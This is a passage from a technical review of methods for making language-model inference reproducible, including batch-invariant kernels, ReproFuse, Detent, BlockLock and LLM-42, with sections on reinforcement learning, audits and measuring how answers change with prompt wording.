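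They tested four models on competition mathematics problems, using one, two, four or eight GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The largest model did not fit on one GPU, so it ran in nine configurations instead of twelve. They sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 with a fixed seed instead of using greedy decoding. The table gives the average number of distinct outputs per AIME'24 problem on L40S GPUs.

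| Model | Configurations | Standard BF16 | Batch-invariant kernels | With TBIK added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With batch-invariant kernels alone, batch size changed the output on four and eight GPUs but not on one or two. This explains the values near 8, because one and two GPUs each allow one output, while four and eight each allow up to three, for a total of up to eight. Batch size probably has no effect on two GPUs because the all-reduce adds only two numbers, and a + b always rounds to the same result as b + a. With more GPUs, the order of addition can change the result.

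With TBIK, the probabilities of the five most likely tokens also matched exactly across configurations. Zhang and colleagues got the same result on a second GPU type, the RTX PRO 6000, but this doesn't show that outputs match between the two types.

The researchers also had to turn off prefix caching and CUDA Graphs, a feature that speeds up kernel launches, on their server. vLLM splits long prompts into chunks in a way users can't control, and when memory was short, this made outputs vary even between runs of the same configuration. To avoid this, they ran Qwen3-32B one request at a time on two L40S GPUs, so that part of the experiment didn't test the effect of batching.

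On four H20 GPUs, the full method took 22% to 63% longer than standard BF16. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of that, and the tree for another 5 to 30. Zhang and colleagues describe their multiplication kernel as a demonstration and say they have not fully optimised it. At large batch sizes, it reached 63% of the speed of NVIDIA's library.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of openly available models, describes batch-invariant kernels for an entire large model in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek wanted the model's results to be identical, bit for bit, in training and in use, partly to make debugging easier.

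Its attention kernels don't split sequences across cores according to load, as is usual. Giving each sequence to one core preserves the order of addition but wastes time when the last round of work has too few sequences to occupy every core. If a GPU has 100 cores and the batch has 108 sequences, the first round uses all 100 cores and the second uses only eight.

DeepSeek therefore wrote two decoding kernels. One processes a whole sequence on a single core and handles the full rounds. The other handles the last, partly filled round by spreading each sequence over several cores, which exchange partial results through fast shared memory. DeepSeek designed the second kernel to add in the same order as the first, so the two should give identical bits. Which kernel processes a request still depends on load, but that no longer affects the result. Xin and colleagues avoid relying on such agreement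 between kernels, but DeepSeek could build it in because it wrote both.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most cases. It kept split-K for one multiplication that has only 24 outputs per token, too few to occupy the GPU at small batch sizes. A separate kernel adds the partial sums in a fixed order, which makes the result repeatable from run to run. Batch invariance would also require splitting the sum into the same number of parts at every batch size, but DeepSeek does not mention this in its description of the kernel.

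DeepSeek calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding "negligible" and that of the whole set of kernels "minimal", but gives no timings for either. It also says its matrix multiplication matches or beats standard split-K "in most major scenarios". Zhang and colleagues measured much higher overhead, but they used unoptimised kernels and also made results independent of the number of GPUs, so their results don't contradict DeepSeek's. Batch invariance comes from the kernels, not the weights, so an operator who runs DeepSeek-V4 with other kernels cannot assume the outputs will be batch-invariant.

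### Higher precision

Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, but the order of addition can still vary. Yuan and colleagues report that running entirely in FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights of the linear layers (the matrix multiplications) in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication.

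LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and in its tests outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. It saves less time than memory because a GPU generating text spends much of its time reading weights, and Cooper and colleagues note that LayerCast reads a temporary FP32 copy twice the size of the stored weights. They also found that the published code leaves the final matrix, which produces the logits, in FP32. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a 128,000-token vocabulary, this uses about 1 GiB more memory than the stated design would.

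LayerCast makes flips rare but does not make the bits identical. When Cooper and colleagues multiplied the same row alone and in larger batches, the bits of the result changed at every larger batch size they tried on the A100 and H100. In BF16, the text differed across the A100, L40S and H100 on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. With LayerCast, it differed on no problems in seven of the twelve combinations of model and test, and on at most 0.51% in the other five.

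They also measured why a small rate remains. Over 2.6 million token positions, about 1% had a margin below 0.1 and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If the difference between two GPUs shifts the margin by Δ, the chance of a flip at one token is about

p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

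The factor of a half is there because a shift can flip the token only if it narrows the margin. Combining this with the formula for compounding over a long answer and the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured gives the following estimates for ρ = 0.1.

| | BF16 | LayerCast, A100 against L40S |
|---|---|---|
| Median shift of the margin | 0.063 | 0.000018 |
| Chance of a flip per token | 0.3% | 0.00009% |
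| Chance of divergence within 1,000 tokens | 96% | 0.09% |
| Chance of divergence within 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

Cooper and colleagues did a more detailed version of this calculation, and their predictions were reasonably close to their measurements, with a median ratio of predicted to measured divergence of 1.5. Making the shift ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer, but they remain possible unless the results are bit-for-bit identical.

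### Different GPU models

Different generations of tensor cores round differently, so even a fixed summation tree can give different bits on two GPU models. In September 2026 Cooper and colleagues published ReproFuse, a replacement for the linear layers that avoids this with four rules:

- Use ordinary FP32 instructions, whose rounding a published standard (IEEE 754) specifies exactly, and never tensor cores.
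- Choose the kernel's settings from the shape of the multiplication alone, never by timing it on the GPU.
- Let the length of the sum determine the split-K segments, and add their results in a fixed order.
- Use the same settings for every batch size up to about 64 tokens.

ReproFuse uses one group of settings for smaller multiplications and another for larger ones, such as those in prefill. Its published test of batch invariance covers only the settings for smaller multiplications, so an operator whose batches switch between the two groups would need to test that case separately.

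Like LayerCast, ReproFuse stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, but it converts each piece of a matrix inside the kernel and never writes out an FP32 copy. This made it 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. However, ReproFuse cannot use tensor cores, which account for much of the H100's advantage, so most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100.

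Cooper and colleagues tested seven multiplications on all three GPUs, and the results matched bit for bit. For complete answers, ReproFuse gave identical text on all three GPUs in eleven of the twelve combinations of language model and test. In the twelfth, the text for one mathematics problem differed between GPUs, but the final answer was the same. At the token where the texts first differed, the top two logits tied exactly on the H100 and were 0.0000038 apart on the other two GPUs.

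They traced that difference to attention in the first layer, which ReproFuse does not replace. Comparing the margins at every token shows how much of the model still lacks a guarantee:

| Positions where the margin matched to the last bit | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| H100 and the other two | 2.3% | 9.6% |

The guarantee across GPU types therefore covers only the model's linear layers. All these experiments ran on one GPU at a time, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Cooper and colleagues consider agreement between GPUs from different vendors an open problem. An auditor who already has outputs from tensor cores can instead try to reproduce them on an ordinary processor with Hawkeye, a 2026 system by Badash and colleagues. Hawkeye emulates the rounding of each NVIDIA generation, and Cooper and colleagues say it is about ten times slower.

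### What lies outside every guarantee

No kernel can preserve outputs when the weights change, and compressing a model into a lower-precision format changes its weights.

Software updates can change the kernels themselves. A new compiler may arrange the same source code differently, and a new default may turn tensor cores back on. Cooper and colleagues found that PyTorch's switch for disabling TF32 has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, so programmers must disable it in each operation separately. An operator who needs to repeat an output years later has to keep the compiled kernels, drivers and libraries as well as the weights.

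Each method's guarantee covers only some hardware configurations. TBIK handles different numbers of GPUs of one type, while ReproFuse handles different GPU types one at a time. Combining a fixed tree with fully specified FP32 arithmetic should in principle cover both, but neither team tested this. The guarantees also don't cover competition for limited expert capacity.

### Acceptance tests

The tests below compare saved outputs, log probabilities or hashes. A hash is a short code computed from all the bits of a result, so two machines can compare large results by exchanging only the codes. Cooper and colleagues generate the test inputs on a CPU from a fixed seed, so every GPU receives the same bits.

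| Claim | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| An RMSNorm or multiplication kernel is batch-invariant | Run one row alone, then at several positions in batches of every size the server uses | The row's bits never change |
| Attention does not depend on caching or on how the server divides the work | Process the same tokens in one prefill, in chunks, token by token, and with cached prefixes of several lengths | All log probabilities match bit for bit |
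| The server is batch-invariant | Run prompts alone, then at full load alongside long prompts that fill the memory | All log probabilities match bit for bit |
| Results do not depend on the number of GPUs | Run the same prompts on every supported number of GPUs, at several batch sizes | One distinct output per prompt and no difference in any log probability |
| Linear layers agree across GPU models | Run the same seeded multiplications on each model, in every shape the server uses | All hashes match |
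| The whole model agrees across GPU models | Generate long answers on each GPU model | All log probabilities match bit for bit |
| Higher precision makes flips rare | Run many prompts in every configuration and count those whose text changes | The 95% upper bound on the rate is below the agreed limit |
| An update changed nothing | Rerun a stored set of prompts and multiplications | All hashes match those saved before the update |

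ReproFuse passes the linear-layer test on the three GPU models but fails the whole-model test. LayerCast fails every test that requires matching bits, so an operator should require only that it stay within an agreed flip rate. Passing a bit test shows that the bits match only for the shapes and prompts tested. To extend the claim to other shapes, engineers also need to show from the kernel's code that nothing outside the request affects the order of addition.

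## Cheaper ways to repeat an output, and when exact repetition is worth its cost

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one request has to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues measured this on an SGLang server, which produced a total of 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to run in SGLang's deterministic mode, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

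Four newer methods avoid much of that overhead. Detent, BlockLock and LLM-42 produce bit-for-bit identical results under stated conditions, while margin regularisation only makes differences rarer.

### Detent: fixing the choice of kernel

Detent, the system by Xin and colleagues, keeps fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the server from switching between them when the batch changes.

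An engineer first writes the server's selection rules as a small program. Suppose it contains these two lines:

```python
splits = 4 if batch_tokens < 64 else 1
tile = 128 if splits > 1 else 64
```

Both values depend on the batch, but `tile` does so only through `splits`, so fixing `splits` at 4 also fixes `tile` at 128. Xin and colleagues call a value fixed this way a *pin*. Detent treats the program as a graph and finds the smallest set of pins that cuts every path from the batch to a choice of kernel. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, the graph contains 8,076 values, and three pins are enough. The whole server needs six pins for that model and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

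Detent then records typical traffic, times the kernels with different pin values, and fixes the fastest set before the server starts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 1.6 million permitted combinations of pin values. Because the operations run one after another, their times add up, so Detent can choose the best values for each operation separately. That leaves 3,020 candidates, and in one case Detent measured only 76 of them. Tuning for one kind of traffic took 10 to 19 minutes.

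The guarantee is exact, and Detent passed every bitwise comparison on both models. But the guarantee holds only if the kernels are batch-invariant, which the operator has to ensure. To do so, Xin and colleagues modified the attention kernel and wrote their own all-reduce. Some 8-bit number formats also break the guarantee, because they scale all the numbers in a batch by a common factor that depends on every request.

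Changing the GPU count, the software version or the pins can change the output too. On GSM8K, Detent chose values that split the attention sums for the lightest load but not for heavier loads, so the two sets of values can give different texts. An operator who retunes the server for speed therefore needs new reference outputs. But keeping the old values after traffic changes can slow the server. At one load, it took 4.17 times as long on long documents with values tuned for chat as with values tuned for long documents, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds.

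### BlockLock: fixing the shape of the batch

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant without changing the kernels or selection rules. The server sorts prompts into length classes that are multiples of 64 tokens. For example, a 150-token prompt can go into the 192-token class with 42 tokens of padding.

In the mode called Rows, every batch contains the same number of requests, each padded to the same width, and the protected request is always in the same row. The other requests can change in content and length, but the kernels always process a batch of the same shape, so they add numbers in the same order. All the requests then decode together.

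The other mode, Pack, places the prompts end to end in one long row, with the protected prompt last. For two prompts of up to 192 tokens each, the row has 384 positions. If the protected prompt has 192 tokens and the other has 180, a dummy segment fills the remaining 12, so the protected prompt never moves. Only the protected request continues after prefill, decoding alone, so Pack suits an audit of one request but not a service that has to answer all of them.

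The guarantee is exact for a fixed batch size, set of length classes, GPU type and software version. Qi and colleagues ran each protected prompt ten times alongside different prompts, using five models and three GPU types. Each prompt's outputs all matched, whereas with ordinary batching only 52.59% of pairs of runs did.

BlockLock also needs kernels that return the same result on every run when given the same input. On the H100, the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library did not, and one prompt running alone gave different answers when repeated. At token 280, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and the top two tokens swapped places. The answers became repeatable once Qi and colleagues disabled that kernel. They did not establish why the kernel varied, but it is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that no kernel between prompt and logits varies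 from run to run.

BlockLock does not yet support prefix caching or splitting long prompts into chunks, and its developers have not tested it on mixture-of-experts models.

### LLM-42: checking tokens and rolling back

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them in a second pass that adds numbers in a fixed order. Operators can turn on this check for individual requests.

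Suppose the first token of an answer is "Your" and the fast kernels continue with "order has left". The verifier processes all four tokens at once and computes which token should follow each.

| Text so far | Fast kernels chose | Verifier chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your | order | order | Keep "order" |
| Your order | has | was | Replace "has" with "was" |
| Your order has | left | shipped | Discard, because the text before it was wrong |

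The answer now reads "Your order was", and fast generation resumes from there. If all three tokens had matched, the server would have kept them and added the verifier's choice for the token after "left". Each check therefore produces at least one accepted token, so generation cannot get stuck. Users see tokens only after the verifier has checked them.

The verifier always processes the same number of tokens, adding dummy tokens at the end of an answer if necessary. It also overwrites the KV cache entries from the fast pass, because these can contain different bits even when the tokens match. The first token needs no check, because LLM-42 doesn't mix a protected prompt with arbitrary other prompts during prefill.

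This guarantee is also exact. It requires position-invariant kernels because a rollback changes where the next check begins. The verifier also uses unsplit attention and, when running on several GPUs, an all-reduce that combines values in a consistent order.

Checking more tokens at a time uses the GPU more efficiently but wastes more work after a mismatch. LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46.4% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches of several answers together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

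The prototype briefly pauses every request on the server during each check, including requests that don't need a repeatable answer. It also can't reuse the prefix cache across requests or conversation turns, because prefill and decode add numbers in different orders.

### Margin regularisation: making near-ties rarer

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, change the model instead of the server. Because rounding flips tokens only at thin margins, they fine-tune the model to have fewer of them. Their training objective is

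L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

where L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, m is the target margin and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. With m = 1.5, a margin of 0.3 adds 1.2λ to the loss, and a margin of 2 adds nothing.

They measured how far batching moved the margin and set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of those shifts. The doubling is more cautious than their argument requires. They doubled the value to allow for one logit falling while the other rises, but a measured shift in the margin already includes both movements.

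Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which by itself makes a model more confident. In a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the penalty reduced token flips on GSM8K from 197 to 128. The share of answers that diverged between running alone and in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on the test also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%.

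The penalty makes flips less likely but cannot rule them out at any target margin, because it only discourages thin margins and leaves the rounding errors the same size. The remaining flips had the same median margin as before, 0.125. The benefit disappeared when models trained on mathematics were tested on programming problems, and some model families gained nothing. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer.

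The study also shows how easily an engineer could overestimate the benefit of such a method. For one model, batching changed more than half of the margins in texts of 256 tokens but none in texts of 512, because the kernels for the longer shape happened to be batch-invariant. An engineer who tested only the longer texts would have found no problem for the method to fix.

Margin regularisation could reduce the number of checks that selective checking needs. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, MarginGate, a 2026 method by Chu, Zhou and Zhang, checks a token only if its margin is below a threshold. It restored repeatable answers on Llama-3.1-8B by checking about 19% of the steps. The fine-tuned model triggered 14% to 19% fewer checks at low thresholds, but the threshold could not safely be lowered because flips still occurred at margins as wide as before.

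### What the methods cost

The developers of each method measured these costs themselves, against different baselines.

| Method | Model and hardware | Baseline | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s | SGLang and vLLM with standard settings | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per output token |
| SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes, in Detent's tests | Same | Same | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
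| BlockLock, Rows mode | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on one GPU, four requests per batch | Standard vLLM | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, in BlockLock's tests | Same | Same | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests protected | Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, 12 requests per second | Standard SGLang | 3% higher median latency |
| LLM-42, all requests protected | Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, chat conversations processed in bulk | Standard SGLang | About 40% lower throughput |
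| Margin regularisation | Qwen2.5-0.5B on an L4, a smaller NVIDIA GPU | Same model fine-tuned without the penalty | No serving cost, but 1.3 to 2.9 points of GSM8K accuracy |

The slowdown from vLLM's batch-invariant mode depends heavily on the test conditions. Qi and colleagues found that the mode took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long as standard vLLM, while Xin and colleagues, who used different models, GPUs and traffic, found that it took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long.

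The largest ratios in Detent's tests come from overloaded servers. If requests arrive faster than a server can answer them, the queue keeps growing, so the measured latency depends partly on how long the test lasts. Xin and colleagues also ran some comparisons with each system at a load it could sustain. In two of these, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent, which is probably closer to what happens in ordinary service.

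BlockLock's figure is for short answers of 64 tokens in fixed-size groups, and it excludes queueing time. Padding can add much more time when the other prompts are far shorter than their length class. On one group of requests from a code-editing workload, Rows in PyTorch took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

Xin and colleagues also adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. Their results imply about 20% higher latency at the request rate and share of protected requests for which Gond and colleagues reported 3%. Detent was faster than LLM-42 in every live-traffic test, although LLM-42 had up to 2.6% higher throughput when processing long documents in bulk with few protected requests.

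That comparison should be read with caution. The adapted version of LLM-42 initially failed one of the team's own checks by 44%, because the check compared it with SGLang's deterministic mode, which had become 1.76 times as fast in the newer version. The team changed the check after seeing the data, and LLM-42 then passed. A new software release can therefore erase an advantage over a deterministic mode.

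### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the strongest practical reason to require exact repetition. In this training, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training is *on-policy* if the answers come from the same model that the trainer is adjusting.

In practice, a fast program such as vLLM generates the answers, and separate training software recomputes their probabilities. The two use the same parameters but different kernels, and may spread the model over different numbers of GPUs, so their probabilities differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that this difference makes the training *off-policy*, as if another model had generated the answers.

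A small example shows how this biases training. Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1. Training should leave it unchanged on average. Let p be the trainer's probability for A and q the server's. REINFORCE, a basic training method, moves the parameters by the reward multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log probability. If the only parameter is the logit of A minus the logit of B, that gradient is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The server writes A with probability q, so the average update is

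q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

If both probabilities are 0.50, the average update is zero. If the server's probability is 0.52 instead, the average update is 0.02, and training favours A even though A is no better than B.

One way to correct for the mismatch is to multiply each update by the trainer's probability for the answer divided by the server's. In this example, the average update then returns to zero. The ratio can become very large for a long answer, so some methods cap it, which leaves part of the error. No correction is needed if the two programs agree bit for bit.

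Thinking Machines Lab did this with its batch-invariant kernels, as Xin and colleagues note. Zhang and colleagues found that such kernels did not eliminate the difference in probabilities between server and trainer when the server spread the model over four GPUs and the trainer did not. Their own kernels, TBIK, which are designed for different numbers of GPUs, did eliminate it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question. The model's first-attempt accuracy reached 0.60 with standard BF16, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels and 0.73 with TBIK. This was one small model on one task, so the gain may differ elsewhere.

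Xin and colleagues built a trainer that uses Detent's kernels and pins. On Llama-3.1-8B, it matched the server's probability for every token over 100 training steps. Standard software matched the probability for between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens.

They also repeated a test from P. Qi, Z. Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the BlockLock group. BF16 training was already known to collapse in this test. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the probabilities still matched at step 600 and the reward reached 0.843, but training took 1.18 times as long per token.

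The result suggests that rounding differences can ruin a training run, but it can't show how often this happens, because the team chose a case known to fail. The standard run also used different training software, so rounding may not explain the whole difference.

LLM-42 makes the server's answers repeatable but doesn't solve this problem, because a trainer processes a complete answer at once, much like prefill, and LLM-42's prefill adds numbers in a different order from its decode.

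### Audits and regression tests

A regression test reruns stored prompts after a software change and checks whether the answers differ. If changes in load alone alter 2.5% of answers, as Xin and colleagues found for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, a suite of 200 prompts will flag about five even if the software has not changed. With repeatable outputs, every difference comes from the update. Engineers still have to decide which differences matter, because a harmless change in rounding also alters some answers.

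An auditor can check a recorded answer by running the request again and comparing the bits. With Detent, this requires the same model, GPUs, software and pins. A match confirms which system produced the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

Tests and audits usually make up a small part of a server's traffic. An operator can use LLM-42 to make just those requests repeatable, or run them on a separate server in a slow deterministic mode. A company that never needs to replay an answer has little reason to use either.

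### The case against determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) argues against making determinism the default. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a test that checks only one fixed output may miss correct solutions the model could have found, as well as rare but dangerous answers. Instead of bit-identical outputs, the paper proposes aiming for a stable distribution of answers and for stable meaning when the wording varies.

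Its evidence includes an experiment with 17 models on four older language tests. The researchers reworded the questions without changing the correct answers, then divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling.

The comparison favours sampling for a reason unrelated to determinism. Greedy decoding gave one answer per question, while the sampling condition took a majority vote over ten answers, which can correct occasional mistakes but used about ten times as much computation. The experiment supports asking each question several times, but it doesn't show that the answers have to be unrepeatable.

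The larger problem is that *Stochastic CHAOS* treats deterministic inference as the same thing as greedy decoding. Batch-invariant kernels make only the logits repeatable, so the software can still sample from them with a seed. SGLang does this by computing a score for each token:

sᵢ = zᵢ/T − ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and uᵢ is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. Choosing the token with the highest score selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The answer repeats as long as the seed and the logits do, and a new seed can change it.

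Xin and colleagues tested this with Detent on three models. At a temperature of 1, all 512 sampled answers from each model stayed bit-for-bit identical across different batches and different uses of the prefix cache. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than standard. SGLang's own deterministic mode was less reliable. Its seeded answers stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone, but changed in all 20 comparisons in which one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

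Seeded sampling addresses most of the paper's concern about safety testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 2% of the time. Greedy decoding may never produce that answer, but sampling with 100 different seeds has an 87% chance of producing it at least once. The tester can then use the recorded seed to reproduce the answer and check whether a change to the system prevents it.

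Uncontrolled rounding is a poor substitute for this kind of sampling because it changes tokens only at near-ties. At a temperature of 1, the toy customer-service agent would choose an action other than "look up the order" 36% of the time. Ordinary rounding errors would never produce those other actions, because the margin of 1.15 is too large for them to overcome.

*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression testing and exact on-policy reinforcement learning. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether ordinary users should get deterministic outputs too. The paper warns that determinism lets anyone who finds a successful attack repeat it reliably. An operator can avoid this by choosing a new random seed for each request and recording it privately. The protection is limited, because an attack that works 2% of the time has about an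 even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts.

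## Measuring how far answers depend on wording

Even if a server always gives the same answer to the same prompt, rewording the question can reverse that answer. Researchers usually test for this by comparing a model's accuracy across several wordings. That comparison can miss most of the reversals, because answers that become correct can offset answers that become wrong, as happens when server load changes.

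### A procedure for wording tests

1. Choose the questions and write several meaning-preserving variants of the prompt.
2. Check that every variant asks for the same thing and has the same right answer.
3. Send every question in every wording at least twice, under the same server conditions.
4. Score what each answer means, not whether it has the expected form, and check a sample of the scores by hand.
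5. Split the variation into repeat, item, wording and wording-by-item parts.

On a server that has passed the bit-for-bit tests, one run per prompt is enough, because a second run would match it.

### Checking that the variants mean the same

If rewording a prompt changes the right answer, a model that answers both versions correctly will look unstable. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can use different words and structures. Context often decides whether two sentences qualify. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same thing only if "the club" refers to a nightclub rather than, for example, a sports club.

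In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) study models that act as judges, grading text by choosing from a few fixed labels. An earlier version of their benchmark failed this check because one instruction swapped the meanings of yes and no, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. They withdrew that version. A program now checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same labels and use the vocabulary of the same task, that neither reverses the question, and that the two are not nearly identical.

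A program like this can't check whether "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that no person or independent model rated their 40 pairs of instructions for equivalence. They print all the instructions, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) discarded prompt templates that no model could reasonably get right. One asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and accepted only "other location". Keeping such templates would have lowered the worst scores and exaggerated the effect of wording.

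There is little doubt that a question comparing two things keeps its meaning when their names are swapped. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, then asked again with the names in the opposite order. The right answer stays the same, and a program can generate thousands of such pairs. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in one position as when it was in the other. Lehmann and colleagues also asked for the smaller item, which tests a model's consistency but changes the question's meaning and reverses the right answer.

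### Splitting the variation into four parts

Suppose an operator tests six questions in three wordings and runs each prompt twice. The table shows how many of each prompt's two answers were right.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
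| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

Half the questions are always answered correctly with one wording and always incorrectly with another. Changing from wording A to B, for example, makes the answer to question 3 wrong and the answer to question 4 right. An operator who compares only averages would miss these changes, because all three wordings are equally accurate overall.

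Question 5 is also unstable, but because of repeat variation rather than wording. Under every wording, the model answers it correctly in one of two runs. With only one run, the operator could not have told question 5 apart from questions 2, 3 and 4.

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of all 36 scores divides exactly into four parts:

total = item + wording + wording-by-item + repeat

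The item part is the variance of the questions' averages, and the wording part is the variance of the wordings' averages. The repeat part is the variance between runs of the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. For the wording-by-item part, the operator computes this deviation for each combination of question and wording:

deviation = average for this prompt − question's average − wording's average + overall average

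For question 2 in wording C, the deviation is 0 − 0.667 − 0.583 + 0.583 = −0.667. The wording-by-item part is the average of the 18 squared deviations.

| Part | Variance | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.090 | 37% | Some questions are harder than others |
| Wording | 0 | 0% | Some wordings are worse for all questions |
| Wording-by-item | 0.111 | 46% | Different questions fail under different wordings |
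| Repeat | 0.042 | 17% | The same prompt gives different results |
| Total | 0.243 | 100% | |

The item part is not a fault. The wording and wording-by-item parts both count as wording sensitivity. An operator who finds a large wording part can switch to a better template, but no single template removes the wording-by-item part, because each one fails on different questions.

Each prompt needs at least two runs. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under either of two wordings, there is a one in eight chance that both runs succeed under one wording and both fail under the other, which looks exactly like an effect of wording. With five runs of each prompt, the chance of such a complete split falls to about one in 500.

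Adding wordings can raise the share of questions whose result changes, and the gap between the best and worst wording, but it can't lower either. In the example, half the questions change over three wordings, but leaving aside question 5, any two wordings disagree on only a third. The rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of wordings, just as a rate of repeat variation needs to be reported with the number of runs.

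### Formats and rankings

The best-known figure on wording sensitivity is a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between semantically equivalent prompt formats, as Sadrieh recounts. It comes from FormatSpread, a method that Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023. They kept the words of a prompt the same and varied formatting such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The figure is for the most extreme case, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

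Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks using paraphrased instructions, evaluating over 6.5 million instances in total. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so two researchers using different wordings could disagree about which model was best.

Larger models were still sensitive to wording at the time. Sadrieh cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat (0.156) than for the 7-billion one (0.133). The larger model scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and about 45 percentage points more with its best.

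### Thirty delimiters

Many tests show the model a few solved questions before the one it has to answer. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 delimiters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. Their main tests were MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

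The table gives the gap between the best and worst delimiter, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, lowest to highest | MMLU gap | ARC-Challenge gap | CommonsenseQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% to 52.0% | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% to 80.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% to 65.0% | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% to 60.2% | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
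| GPT-4o | 33.0% to 78.6% | 45.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's summary gives an MMLU gap of 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, but its full results include a lower score, obtained with the dollar sign as the delimiter. Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first on MMLU by choosing the delimiter.

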